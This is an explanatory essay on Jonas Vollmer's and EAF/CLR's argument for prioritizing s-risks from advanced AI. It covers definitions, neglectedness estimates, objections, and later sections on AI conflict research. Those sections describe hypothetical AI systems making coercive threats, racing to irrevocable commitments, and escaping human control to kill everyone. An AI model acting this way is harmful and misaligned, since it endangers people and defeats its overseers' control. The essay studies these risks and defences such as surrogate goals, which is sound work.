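# Jonas Vollmer's case for prioritizing suffering risks from advanced AI

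## What suffering risks are, and Vollmer's part in the work on them

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The idea developed among a small group of researchers and grantmakers within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Jonas Vollmer co-directed the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), one of the organisations behind the idea. In plans, fund announcements and guidelines, mostly from 2017 to 2020, he and his colleagues argued that effective altruists should work to prevent both human extinction and astronomical suffering from advanced AI.

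### S-risks and the neighbouring ideas

The argument starts from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* splits this view into a moral claim, that future beings matter, and a practical one, that people alive today can predictably make things better for them. One can accept the first and doubt the second. What gives the moral claim its force is the possible size of the future. If humans or their descendants settle space, or if computers come to run minds, there could be vastly more sentient beings than Earth has now. (Whether a digital mind could suffer at all is a disputed question in philosophy.)

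The worry about s-risks is that many of those beings might not lead good lives. The guide sorts the ways this could happen by cause. Suffering could be a by-product of a large project, as when a civilisation runs detailed simulations of evolution without caring what the simulated animals feel. Someone could cause it on purpose, such as a cruel ruler with powerful technology or an AI that harms others to get its way. Or it could arise without anyone causing it, as the suffering of wild animals does today, and persist because nobody with the power to stop it thinks it worth the effort. The guide's nearest precedent is factory farming. New technology made people richer and also let them raise and kill animals in numbers no earlier society could have managed, about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

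An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. An existential risk, or x-risk, is broader and covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed every human would be both, but it would not be an s-risk because it would not cause suffering on a cosmic scale. A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even with everyone still alive. If an AI killed all humans and then filled the galaxy with suffering minds, the outcome would fall into all three categories. A vast, flourishing civilisation in which a tiny fraction of the inhabitants lived in misery might count as an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have fulfilled most of its potential. Much of the difficulty in defining s-risks comes from this last kind of case.

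### Vollmer's roles

Vollmer's background is in medicine and economics. In November 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) set up a fund to reduce s-risks from AI. *Launching the EAF Fund*, published by the foundation, lists him as its Co-Executive Director, responsible for strategic direction, general management and communication with the EA community. He was one of the fund's three managers and an adviser to the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund with a wider remit. He later became Executive Director of EA Funds, the platform through which donors give to funds of this kind. By April 2025 he was at Macroscopic Ventures, which invests in AI companies and makes grants, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described him that month as a venture capitalist. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, listed him as chief operating officer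 and noted that he also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures. By early December 2026 the project no longer listed him on its team.

Vollmer worked on s-risks mainly as a strategist, manager and grantmaker. His two fellow managers at the EAF Fund had done more of the conceptual work. Lukas Gloor helped coin the term "s-risk" and developed the idea of worst-case AI safety. Brian Tomasik had written at length about ethics, animals and AI from a suffering-focused perspective, which gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. An EAF plan is therefore evidence of the organisation's views, but only sometimes of Vollmer's. He and a fellow manager disagreed on at least one important question.

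### From community building to s-risks

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) did not begin as an organisation for s-risks. In its plans for 2018, EAF, then based in Berlin, described itself as a charity that raised money for other EA charities, built the German-speaking EA community and researched s-risks. It supported 32 local groups, and its fundraising project, Raising for Effective Giving, had collected about €3 million from the poker world since 2014. It also had a project on wild-animal suffering and was preparing a campaign for a ballot initiative on development aid, which it thought might do as much good as donating several million to the most effective global health charities. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) carried out the s-risk research and was allocated 33% of EAF's provisional budget of about 954,000 Swiss francs. Community building was allocated 28%, fundraising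 24% and the wild-animal project, which relied on earmarked donations, 14%.

A third of the budget was a large share but not a majority. Still, EAF was fairly clearly moving towards a focus on s-risks. Its vision statement promised "special attention on steering the future away from dystopian outcomes", and one of the two measures it would use to judge its community project was how many people changed careers to reduce s-risks. Development aid work was among the first things the foundation would drop if money ran short, though donors who wanted it to continue could write to Vollmer.

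During 2018 EAF handed off its community building. In November it launched the EAF Fund with a balance of $68,638 and expected to grant between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year. It then moved to London to attract staff more easily and to be near researchers there and in Oxford. It also hired Jesse Clifton as research director and published a research agenda on conflict and cooperation involving advanced AI. On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and the organisation stopped using the EAF name except for its legal entities.

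The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained in a notice why it had replaced its old names. "Foundational Research Institute" had come to seem confusing and grandiose for a small group, and British law restricts the word "institute". "Effective Altruism Foundation" no longer described the staff's work and was easy to mix up with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team started with more than 600 ideas for a new name. They left out "suffering" because, in their experience, academics and others outside EA associated the word with direct charity or activism for present-day causes. They put the focus on suffering in the tagline and mission statement, and hoped that "risk" would convey some of it.

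EAF had made a similar choice with its fund in 2018. It seriously considered the name "S-risk Fund" but rejected it as harder to raise money under, particularly from people who did not know the EA vocabulary, such as professional poker players. One commenter on the launch post objected that such donors might give because they knew the people who ran the fund, without understanding what it was for. The fund's side replied that EAF always told donors the fund aimed to reduce suffering in the long-term future. They added that where donors had no informed opinion on a question such as population ethics (how to value lives that may or may not come to exist), a fundraiser could fill in the details with a plausible view that a significant part of the community held. This answers a charge of deception, which the commenter had not made, better than it answers the complaint about clarity. When the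 commenter pressed the point, the fund's side conceded that a new name might make sense if a good one turned up.

### A future with 10^35 happy people

The term "s-risk" caused more difficulty than the fund's name. In its guide, CLR credits the definition to a 2016 paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, but gives a later wording. In 2018 the definition depended on the absolute amount of suffering, regardless of what else the future contained. EAF gave the example of an event that led to a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones, which would be an s-risk.

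In absolute terms, 10^25 unhappy lives would be a catastrophe beyond anything in history, but they would make up only about one life in ten billion. At that rate, a population the size of present-day humanity would on average contain less than one unhappy person. A commenter on the launch of the EAF Fund wrote that such a future would be "a pretty amazing outcome" and not something to prevent. The fund's mission at the time was to address "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI, which made it sound as if this future were among the worst cases. In its announcement, the fund also favoured research that would keep outcomes "comparatively benign" if attempts to make AI safe failed. The commenter therefore asked whether the fund regarded human extinction as the benign outcome and the mostly happy future as the bad one.

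It takes an extreme moral view to rank them that way. Count an empty future as zero, each happy life as +1 and each unhappy life as −w, where w is the weight one gives to an unhappy life compared with a happy one. The value of the future in the example is then

10^35 − w × 10^25,

which is negative only if w is greater than 10^10. One unhappy life would have to outweigh ten billion happy ones, more than the number of people now alive. Much depends on what "unhappy" means, since a life of unbroken torture deserves a larger w than a life of mild disappointment, and the example leaves this open. There are also moral views on which no finite w is large enough. Some forms of negative utilitarianism, for instance, hold that no quantity of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering.

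One of Vollmer's two fellow managers replied that the fund did not treat extinction as the comparatively benign outcome. The manager personally held that view, but said Vollmer would agree with the commenter that the mostly happy future was "vastly better". This is second-hand evidence of what Vollmer believed, though it comes from a close colleague writing in public about a fund they ran together. It suggests that he was far from believing that only suffering counts. The manager also said the disagreement would not affect grants, because the managers wanted to avoid anything slightly good on some plausible moral views but very bad on others.

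A further comment from the fund's side explained how that might work. If a future is close to utopian except for one problem that makes a small minority suffer, almost every moral view favours solving that problem, and only a few would favour a "solution" that also removed the happy majority. The comment's author conceded that influence over the distant future is crude and that a suitably targeted remedy may not exist. The author thought it could be right to accept a somewhat higher chance of extinction in return for a lower chance of s-risks, but only for futures that nearly everyone would call terrible or for those that held most of the expected suffering. The author doubted that a future with ten billion happy people for each unhappy one belonged in either group. Critics of the fund could reasonably have wanted a firmer position, but this one is still much narrower than the one the commenter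 feared.

### Two attempts at a better definition

The manager who replied also conceded the point about language. EAF was already thinking of reserving "s-risk" for the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the future's expected suffering. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, summed over all possible futures. The proposal makes sense if the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme, unlikely scenarios account for most of the total. EAF changed the fund's mission to addressing "the worst s-risks" from AI, which implies that there are other s-risks.

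After the renaming, someone at CLR redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" meant relative to expected future suffering. The comparison included only suffering that people can influence, since there may be far more in the universe that nobody can.

This handles the awkward example fairly well. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future with 10^35 suffering individuals, and that we can affect that chance. That future contributes 10^33 to expected suffering. The 10^25 unhappy individuals in the mostly happy future are one hundred-millionth of that, so the event that leads to their future is no longer an s-risk. If the chance of the terrible future were negligible, that event could count as an s-risk again.

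The new definition counts an event as an s-risk if it would raise suffering well above what we already expect. Another commenter then found a case that this definition might get wrong. Suppose a catastrophe that would cause a tremendous amount of suffering is 99.9999999% certain to happen. Expected future suffering already includes all but a billionth of the suffering it would cause, so if it happened, suffering would exceed the expected amount by only that billionth. The definition would exclude the catastrophe because we already expect it, and hardly anyone would want to say that it isn't an s-risk.

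The commenter's fix was to compare the world in which the event happens with the world in which it does not. The difference is all of S, which is large relative to B + pS unless B is much larger than S, so the catastrophe counts as an s-risk again. The commenter also suggested that it might be more intuitive to measure S against B alone, the suffering expected from other causes.

Both versions keep an odd feature that the commenter also pointed out. Suppose one event has a 10% chance of causing 1 unit of suffering, and a second, unrelated event has a one in 100,000 chance of causing 1,000 units. Expected suffering is 0.11 units, and the first event is a significant part of it. If we then learn that the second event also has a 10% chance, expected suffering rises to about 100 units and the first event stops being an s-risk, although nothing about it has changed. A grantmaker choosing among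 dangers may not mind this, because the second event has become more urgent. It is less satisfactory in a term meant to name a kind of catastrophe, since two people could agree on everything about an event and still disagree on whether it is an s-risk.

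## The argument for giving suffering risks priority

A definition of s-risks cannot show that anyone should work on them. In a talk in Boston, the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks. "Worst" here means affecting the most beings most severely, and s-risks are the worst in that sense because Daniel defined them that way. The argument leaves out how probable a risk is, how much anyone can do about it (its tractability) and how little others are already doing (its neglectedness). If s-risks had no chance of happening, working on them would be pointless however bad they were.

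Vollmer and his colleagues needed a longer argument. They never published it as a list of premises, but their plans, guidelines and talks support this reconstruction:

1. The long-term future matters greatly.
2. Advanced AI may do much to shape it.
3. Some of the futures that AI could bring about contain astronomical suffering.
4. Work done now can make those futures less likely.
5. Few people do that work.

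Vollmer concludes that more of the money and talent available for improving the long-term future should go to s-risks. This is a claim about where the next donation or researcher would do the most good. Someone could accept all five premises and still think that preventing extinction is a better use of that money and talent.

Even people who care most about suffering may doubt the first premise, since there is plenty of suffering now and helping its victims has more certain results. Lukas Gloor, Vollmer's fellow fund manager, granted in 2018 that there were many arguments for such work, but he thought most of the expected value of our actions lay in the long term, and gave an example. Suppose 10% of possible futures carry on much like the present and another 10% contain suffering on a cosmic scale. Let an ordinary future contain 1 unit of suffering and a terrible one S units. Turning every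 ordinary future into a paradise would remove 0.1 units of expected suffering. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the ordinary one would remove 0.01 × (S − 1), which is more whenever S is above 11. With cosmic suffering, S would be vastly larger, so a far smaller shift could still remove more expected suffering than creating the paradises would. The example doesn't show that anyone knows how to bring about even a tiny shift.

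A moral version of the objection is that we owe empathy to the victim in front of us, even if s-risk work would prevent more suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, rejects this as a reason against a strong focus on s-risks, but still wants significant resources to go to current suffering.

### What donors had to accept

When EAF asked for money for 2020, it offered donors three alternative grounds for giving. A donor could

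- give significant credence to some form of suffering-focused ethics,
- think s-risks not unlikely compared with very good futures, or
- think s-risk work particularly neglected and reasonably tractable.

The donor also had to have some confidence in EAF's priorities and strategy, such as believing there was at least a 5–10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. EAF advised everyone else to give to EA Funds or to a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, chosen at random, decides where it goes.

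Those 20 years run to the end of 2039. In 2019 a donor could reasonably have doubted the figure. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so an estimate below 5% would be hard to defend. This makes work on AI risk in general look more urgent, but it is a much weaker reason to prioritize s-risks over extinction, because the same systems could cause either. Rapid AI progress also leaves less time for slow theoretical research to produce useful results.

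Of the three grounds, Vollmer and his colleagues put the least weight on pessimism. In *Our plans for 2019*, published in December 2018, Vollmer and Stefan Torges, who had recently joined him as co-executive director, told donors with a suffering-focused ethic that EAF was their best bet for improving the long-term future. For other donors they gave two possible reasons to reach the same conclusion: s-risks were particularly neglected within EA given their expected tractability, or the donor was unusually pessimistic about the quality of the future. They called neglectedness the stronger reason.

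In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) conceded that most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. They concluded that the best case for s-risk work comes from "fairly strong normative assumptions or neglectedness considerations". They cited no survey, and they had a motive to stress the optimism because they were trying to discourage writing that might make extinction look attractive. But the admission was also awkward for people raising money for s-risk work, and I see no good reason to doubt that they meant it.

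Gloor, who co-wrote the guidelines, had given an estimate in 2018 that sounds much gloomier. He wrote that a near-perfect future was about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space colonisation leads to much less happiness. The two statements are compatible because many of those less happy futures could still contain far more happiness than suffering, and Gloor thought that futures with cosmic suffering and almost no happiness were very rare.

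For anyone without a suffering-focused ethic, the case for prioritizing suffering risks has to depend mainly on how neglected they are. A fellow manager said Vollmer would much prefer the mostly happy future to extinction, and anyone with that preference probably doesn't hold a suffering-focused ethic. Vollmer's public statements on the question date mostly from 2017 to 2020, and the lack of later ones doesn't indicate that he changed his mind.

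### How far neglectedness goes

The following numbers are invented. Suppose extinction is 10 times as likely as an s-risk that would be equally bad, and that work against extinction gets 100 times as much money. Suppose also that returns fall in proportion to spending, so that doubling the money in a field halves the good that the next dollar does. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

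probability × badness × tractability ÷ current spending.

| Invented case | Next dollar against extinction | Next dollar against the s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tractability | 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
| S-risk work is 20 times less tractable | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| As above, but the donor thinks the s-risk 5 times as bad | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Equal tractability, but a tenth of extinction spending also reduces the s-risk | 0.1 | 1 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.09 |

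With equal tractability, a dollar does 10 times as much good against the s-risk, even though extinction is much more likely. If s-risk work is 20 times less tractable, extinction work does twice as much good per dollar. A moderately suffering-focused donor might still favor s-risk work. EAF's third ground therefore combined neglectedness with tractability, since a problem can be neglected because nobody knows how to work on it.

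One difficulty with the last row is that if a modest part of existing AI safety work already reduces s-risks, they are much less neglected than the budgets of s-risk organisations suggest. In the Foundational Research Institute talk, Daniel said that the institute was, as far as he knew, the only EA organisation with an explicit focus on s-risks, but that some of the work at other AI safety groups arguably reduced them too. He thought that work aimed specifically at s-risks was neglected, and that there might still be easy gains there because nobody had been looking for them. David Althaus and Gloor suggested why so few people were looking. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), they complained that discussions of the future tended to centre on extinction and utopia, as if survival would always turn out well.

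The field had little money. EAF's whole budget for 2020 was $994,000, and that covered more than research. Yet the EAF Fund made only six grants in 2019, worth $221,306, and left another $600,000 unspent, partly because it had failed to hire a grantmaking analyst. So an extra dollar may have been worth less than the formula implies, because the field was short of people and of projects to fund. A year earlier, Torges and Vollmer had told undecided donors that EAF's improved finances were a reason to give elsewhere that year, and that they did not know how many opportunities existed to fund such work outside EAF.

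These figures have since changed. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts grants by Vollmer's later organisation at around $30 million in 2025, about 30 times EAF's 2020 budget. The organisation aims to reduce existential risks from conflict and from the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors, and to improve AI welfare. Only some of these grants would count as s-risk work, and spending on AI safety in general has grown too, but the 2018 claim that s-risk work is neglected needs to be checked again.

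### Too improbable, or too hard to prevent?

Suffering on a cosmic scale sounds like science fiction, and it seems so specific an outcome that one might expect it only if somebody set out to cause it. Daniel replied that our sense of what is likely depends on how easily we can recall examples, so it is a poor guide to things that have never happened. S-risks would also require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already discuss, namely superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can feel.

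No one would have to want the suffering for it to happen. The first artificial minds might be unable to communicate, and their makers could make huge numbers of them suffer without noticing. A superintelligent AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, might create sentient "worker" programs that learn through something like pain. Conflict between agents could also cause suffering. Daniel thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI with the ultimate goal of creating suffering, but he considered evil intent only a tiny part of the problem.

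Daniel denied that this is a form of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of hell overrides everything else. He argued that Pascal's reasoning gives no grounds for thinking one hell more likely than any other, while people who worry about s-risks start from scientific theories and what we know about the world, and claim that the probability is more than negligible. He also claimed that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction from AI, and that anyone who worried about only one of them had the burden of proof.

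This last step is weak, because two outcomes can depend on the same technologies without being similarly likely. An AI could kill everyone without creating a single mind, whereas most of Daniel's routes to an s-risk also require that artificial minds can suffer, that they exist in vast numbers and that nobody with the power to stop it does so. Gloor partly answered this by pointing out that there are many separate routes, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. He also argued that even a 5% credence in digital suffering matters a lot when the stakes are this large. I think these replies show that the probability of an s-risk isn't negligible. They don't bring it anywhere near the probability of extinction, but the neglectedness argument doesn't depend on that.

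The objection from tractability is harder to answer. Daniel claimed only that reducing s-risks was "at least minimally tractable". His toy example was an AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would stop any suffering from lasting longer. He also mentioned international cooperation, which could make conflict less likely. He answered the worry that s-risks were too strange to attract support by saying that people had ridiculed concern about superintelligent AI ten years earlier, but Bill Gates had since endorsed a book about it. That shows a strange idea can win support if the arguments are good, but not that there is useful work to fund.

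Work in this area might also do harm. Gloor worried about near misses, in which an AI has goals close to human values but wrong in an important way. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might create vast numbers of miserable ones if its idea of happiness were faulty, while an AI with random goals would have less reason to create minds at all. Gloor still expected work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for reducing suffering if researchers paid little attention to such failures, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid them. Gloor presented this judgement about a young field as uncertain.

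### Could a good future outweigh the suffering?

Many longtermists would accept that s-risks are possible but reply that the future will probably contain far more happiness than suffering. On that view, the most important thing is that there is a future at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) defend a version of this in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They argue that our descendants will tend to have values we would endorse on reflection, including a concern for the welfare of others, and will have the technology to act on them. They also offer arguments meant to persuade people who care mostly about suffering. If humans die out, some other civilisation might settle space and behave worse, whereas surviving humans might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Efforts to prevent extinction also make lesser catastrophes less likely, which matters because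 the survivors might build a worse world.

A later critique of the article attacked the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Suppose one world has N people, each with a wonderful life worth h. Another has M people in pure torment, each with a life worth −s, and K people whose lives are barely worth living, each worth a tiny amount ε. If we simply add everything up, the second world is better whenever

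K > (N × h + M × s) ÷ ε.

Some number K is large enough to make the second world better, however wonderful the first world is and however many people are in torment in the second. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Counting suffering as 10 or 1,000 times as important doesn't avoid it, because this only raises the K required. The critic preferred views on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. But these views have the unwelcome implication that a single case of such suffering would outweigh a paradise of any size. A defender of adding up can also say that we find the conclusion repugnant only because nobody can really imagine so many lives. The critic answered that evolution biases us in the other direction, by inclining us to think life is worth its suffering. Neither side has a decisive argument, and the critic concluded that we should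 be very uncertain which kind of view is right.

Values alone make s-risks the top priority only if they weigh suffering much more heavily than happiness. Gloor estimated that reducing extreme suffering would have to count as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best kind of happiness. With lower ratios, much would depend on the details.

Some effective altruists have argued that because we are uncertain about what matters, we should protect humanity first and let wiser descendants decide. If those descendants come to think that suffering matters most, they can choose not to settle space, or to settle it very carefully. Gloor considered this argument much overrated, because most of the danger has already passed if thoughtful, altruistic people who are willing to change course are in control. He was more worried about futures in which such people never gain control, which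 keeping humanity alive does nothing by itself to prevent. Gloor granted that the argument had some force, particularly for people who already gave substantial credence to the value of creating happy lives.

Knutsson reaches a similar concern without adding up happiness and suffering. It can be right to drive slightly less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, but it would be wrong to put pedestrians at the same risk merely to heighten someone's pleasure. Knutsson thinks that creating a vast happy civilisation is more like the second case. The people who would suffer if it went wrong cannot consent, and they are not the people who would be happy if it went well. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least do not increase it.

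Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, though he says the analysis does not depend on this. The comparison is a good argument against a plan to fill space with new people, but a weaker one against preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone now alive. Those people would lose their lives, so saving them is not merely a way of adding to somebody's pleasure. Knutsson agrees that we should treat such deaths like those in any other mass disaster, but his rule would still restrict how we prevent them. I don't know of anything by Vollmer that endorses such a rule.

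Most of these points don't undermine the neglectedness argument. Even if the future is very good in expectation, and extinction therefore terrible, the next researcher could still do more good by working on s-risks. Brauner made a related concession when discussing the article, expressing more confidence that reducing extinction risk was good than that it was the best thing to work on. Knutsson expects the main objection to s-risk work to be about what else the same effort could achieve.

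### Why the case does not oppose preventing extinction

Neglectedness can only justify a shift at the margin, because s-risk work becomes less neglected as it gets more money. In the first invented case above, the best split of the 101 units of money would give the s-risk one eleventh, or about 9 units, instead of its current 1. Most of the money would still go to preventing extinction. If s-risk work were 20 times less tractable, even 1 unit would be too much.

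The case for preventing biological and nuclear catastrophes is weaker on a purely suffering-focused view. Gloor thought that such a catastrophe would most likely delay space colonisation without stopping it, and estimated that preventing all of them would make colonisation 10–20% more likely. Because colonisation makes suffering on a cosmic scale possible, he tentatively judged that preventing these catastrophes could be bad on balance for someone who cared only about suffering. He did not conclude that such a person should oppose prevention, let alone make extinction more likely. People can have duties to respect what others want as well as a duty to reduce suffering, and most people want humanity to survive. Gloor also thought that people with different values would all do better by cooperating, and that anyone unsure about population ethics had a further reason to look for work that was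 good on several views.

Preventing extinction and preventing s-risks overlap most in work on AI. An AI that escapes human control could kill everyone and then settle space for its own purposes, so preventing the extinction may also prevent the suffering. In 2022 a member of a group that had set out to criticise Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave a 30% chance that reducing extinction risk would be good if it changed nothing else, and a 75% chance that the work people actually do to prevent extinction is good, largely because AI alignment also reduces s-risks. These were one newcomer's guesses, but they show how much can depend on which extinction risk is being reduced. Daniel made the same distinction in the Foundational Research Institute talk. He said disaster shelters may help humanity survive but do little to improve the future that follows, while AI safety work can do both, though a given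 project may help much more with one than the other. He expected some longtermists to keep working against extinction and others against s-risks, and did not think everyone had to choose the same priority.

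## Why the case led to research on conflict between AI systems

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019), Vollmer explained why his organisation focused on s-risks from conflict by quoting the preface to its new research agenda. According to the preface, s-risks can come from malevolence, accident or conflict, and those from conflict are "among the most important, tractable, and neglected". The organisation worried most about strategic threats, which are commitments to cause harm unless another party gives way. It thought that such threats by powerful AI systems, or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

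Jesse Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics, was the agenda's main author, and the technical ideas came from him and other researchers. Vollmer based the organisation's research plans on the agenda, intended to have it presented at research groups, on podcasts and at an EA conference, and helped to run a fund that paid for related work.

Threats stand out among the causes of s-risks because the harm is deliberate and targeted. Factory farming causes suffering as a by-product, so a cheaper way of making meat could end it. Someone making a threat picks the harm the target most wants to avoid, so anyone who cares about the suffering of others gives opponents a reason to threaten to cause it. The writer who summarised the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda for the Alignment Newsletter saw "a very clear path" from carrying out such threats to s-risks. That outcome could still be unlikely,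 however, and the case for this research depends on how often capable agents would carry out threats that lead to it.

### How a threat ends in harm

Suppose one AI wants a resource that another controls. It commits to causing harm if the other refuses to hand the resource over, perhaps by building a successor system that will cause the harm automatically, and then makes its demand. The second AI may still refuse, because it doubts the threat or has a policy of never giving in. The first AI then causes the harm because of its commitment, even though it no longer gains anything by doing so.

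Some invented numbers show why an agent might take this gamble. Let the resource be worth 10 units to each side. Carrying out the threat costs the threatener 5 units and does 100 units of harm to what the target values. If the target refuses with probability q, the threatener's average gain is

10 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 10 − 15q,

which is positive whenever q is below two thirds. The threatener can therefore profit even if the target refuses more than half the time, and each refusal does 100 units of harm.

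In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) treated such outcomes as inefficient, since both sides would have preferred a deal. He drew on the political scientist James Fearon, who gave three reasons why rational states might fight anyway: they may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information and a motive to lie about it, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

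Clifton thought the last reason was the least plausible, because of an argument by another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 units. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 15 units by fighting. On average, war leaves the first country with 45 units and the second with 25. If they trust the same war simulator, they can instead run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner, which gives them 60 and 40 on average. Both do better, without dividing the territory. The remaining obstacles are commitment and information, and Clifton expected advanced AI to change both. AI systems might be able to alter their own code, build successors and inspect one another's workings. This could make their promises more reliable, but also their threats.

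### Commitment races

Clifton illustrated the danger with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In his version, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if neither does they get −10 each. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games. But a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Both therefore want to do this first, and if they do it at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

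Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, extended this to AI systems that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to yield, and will itself yield to credible threats. It can therefore gain a lot by committing before the others. The order depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, so two agents can both commit first if neither knows about the other.

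This can end badly even if the AIs are not greedy. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units, of which the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 66.7 and the second 33.3. If the first has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, they demand 116.7 units between them, and each regards the other as a bully it must punish.

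Kokotajlo argued that even a highly intelligent system might not avoid this. The incentive is to commit early, before thinking things through, so the system may have made the commitment when it was less wise. Damaging fights are fairly rare among humans, but he argued that AIs might be different because software can bind itself more firmly than a person can, some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and reputation might restrain them less. He did not think disaster was the default outcome and was not certain that the problem was big.

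The argument depends on agents being able to make irrevocable commitments faster than others can check them. If checking were instant, the second agent would see the first one's commitment and could adapt. Clifton asked whether more transparency would help, and found that it could either help or make things worse. A country that monitors its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device. But transparency can also encourage irrevocable commitments, because in a game of chicken there is little point in throwing out your steering wheel if the other driver can't see it.

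### Redirecting threats

One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, a harmless goal given to an AI so that opponents threaten that goal instead of what the AI's owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. In 2018 the EAF Fund gave surrogate goals as an example of the fail-safe research it wanted to support.

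Suppose a target AI refuses 20% of threats, and each refused threat is carried out and does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units per threat. Its owner then makes it care as much about some harmless event, such as the threatener burning its own money, as it does about the threatened harm. If all threats shift to that event and bargaining otherwise stays the same, the target still refuses 20% of the time, but the real harm falls to 0. The threatener still gets its way 80% of the time, so it has no reason to resist the change, and the two sides don't have to agree on what would be fair.

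The proposal can fail if the threatener doesn't believe that the AI cares about the surrogate. If only half the threats shift to the surrogate, 10 units of expected harm remain. The new threat must also be no harder to carry out than the old one, and if the AI cares about both goals equally, the threatener may still not bother to switch. To encourage the switch, the owner could make the AI care slightly more about the surrogate or give in less often to the original kind of threat, but the second option is risky if the threatener ignores the surrogate.

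The "otherwise the same" condition is also hard to meet. An owner with less to lose may be tempted to refuse threats more often. If the AI refuses 80% of threats and a quarter of all threats still target the owner's real values, the expected harm is 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20, and the surrogate hasn't reduced it. A threatener who expects this has good reason to keep making real threats.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a measure that changes how agents bargain so that all of them do better whatever their original strategies were. Another kind is accepting the result of a simulated war. In an agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed three reasons why an agent might still decline such a measure. The other side might bargain harder once it expected a softer fallback, much as insured people may take more risks. The other side might also refuse to take part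 and bargain harder anyway. Or each side might insist on a different improvement, which would recreate the original dispute. In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents avoid all three problems, but their result assumes that the agents commit independently and can verify what the others would have done in other circumstances. It is an open question how far those assumptions can be relaxed.

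CLR expects capable AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, which weakens the case for working on them now. But CLR argues that people or early AIs might rule them out by mistake. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. Simple precautions against such mistakes might be worth taking, but this is a much narrower case for the research than the claim that AIs would otherwise have no way to avoid conflict.

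### Tests on language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether an AI can hold a surrogate goal at all. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario and checked whether it gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it normally gave in to the original one.

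They compared four methods:

- a prompt explaining the surrogate goal,
- further training on example responses,
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat and answers that in a fresh context, and
- the same procedure with a model trained to do the translation.

The trained model matched its normal behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, which matters because people could be put off surrogate goals if an AI wasted its owner's resources protecting banknotes. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by about 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The simple prompt changed it by more than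 10 points when the model answered without reasoning first.

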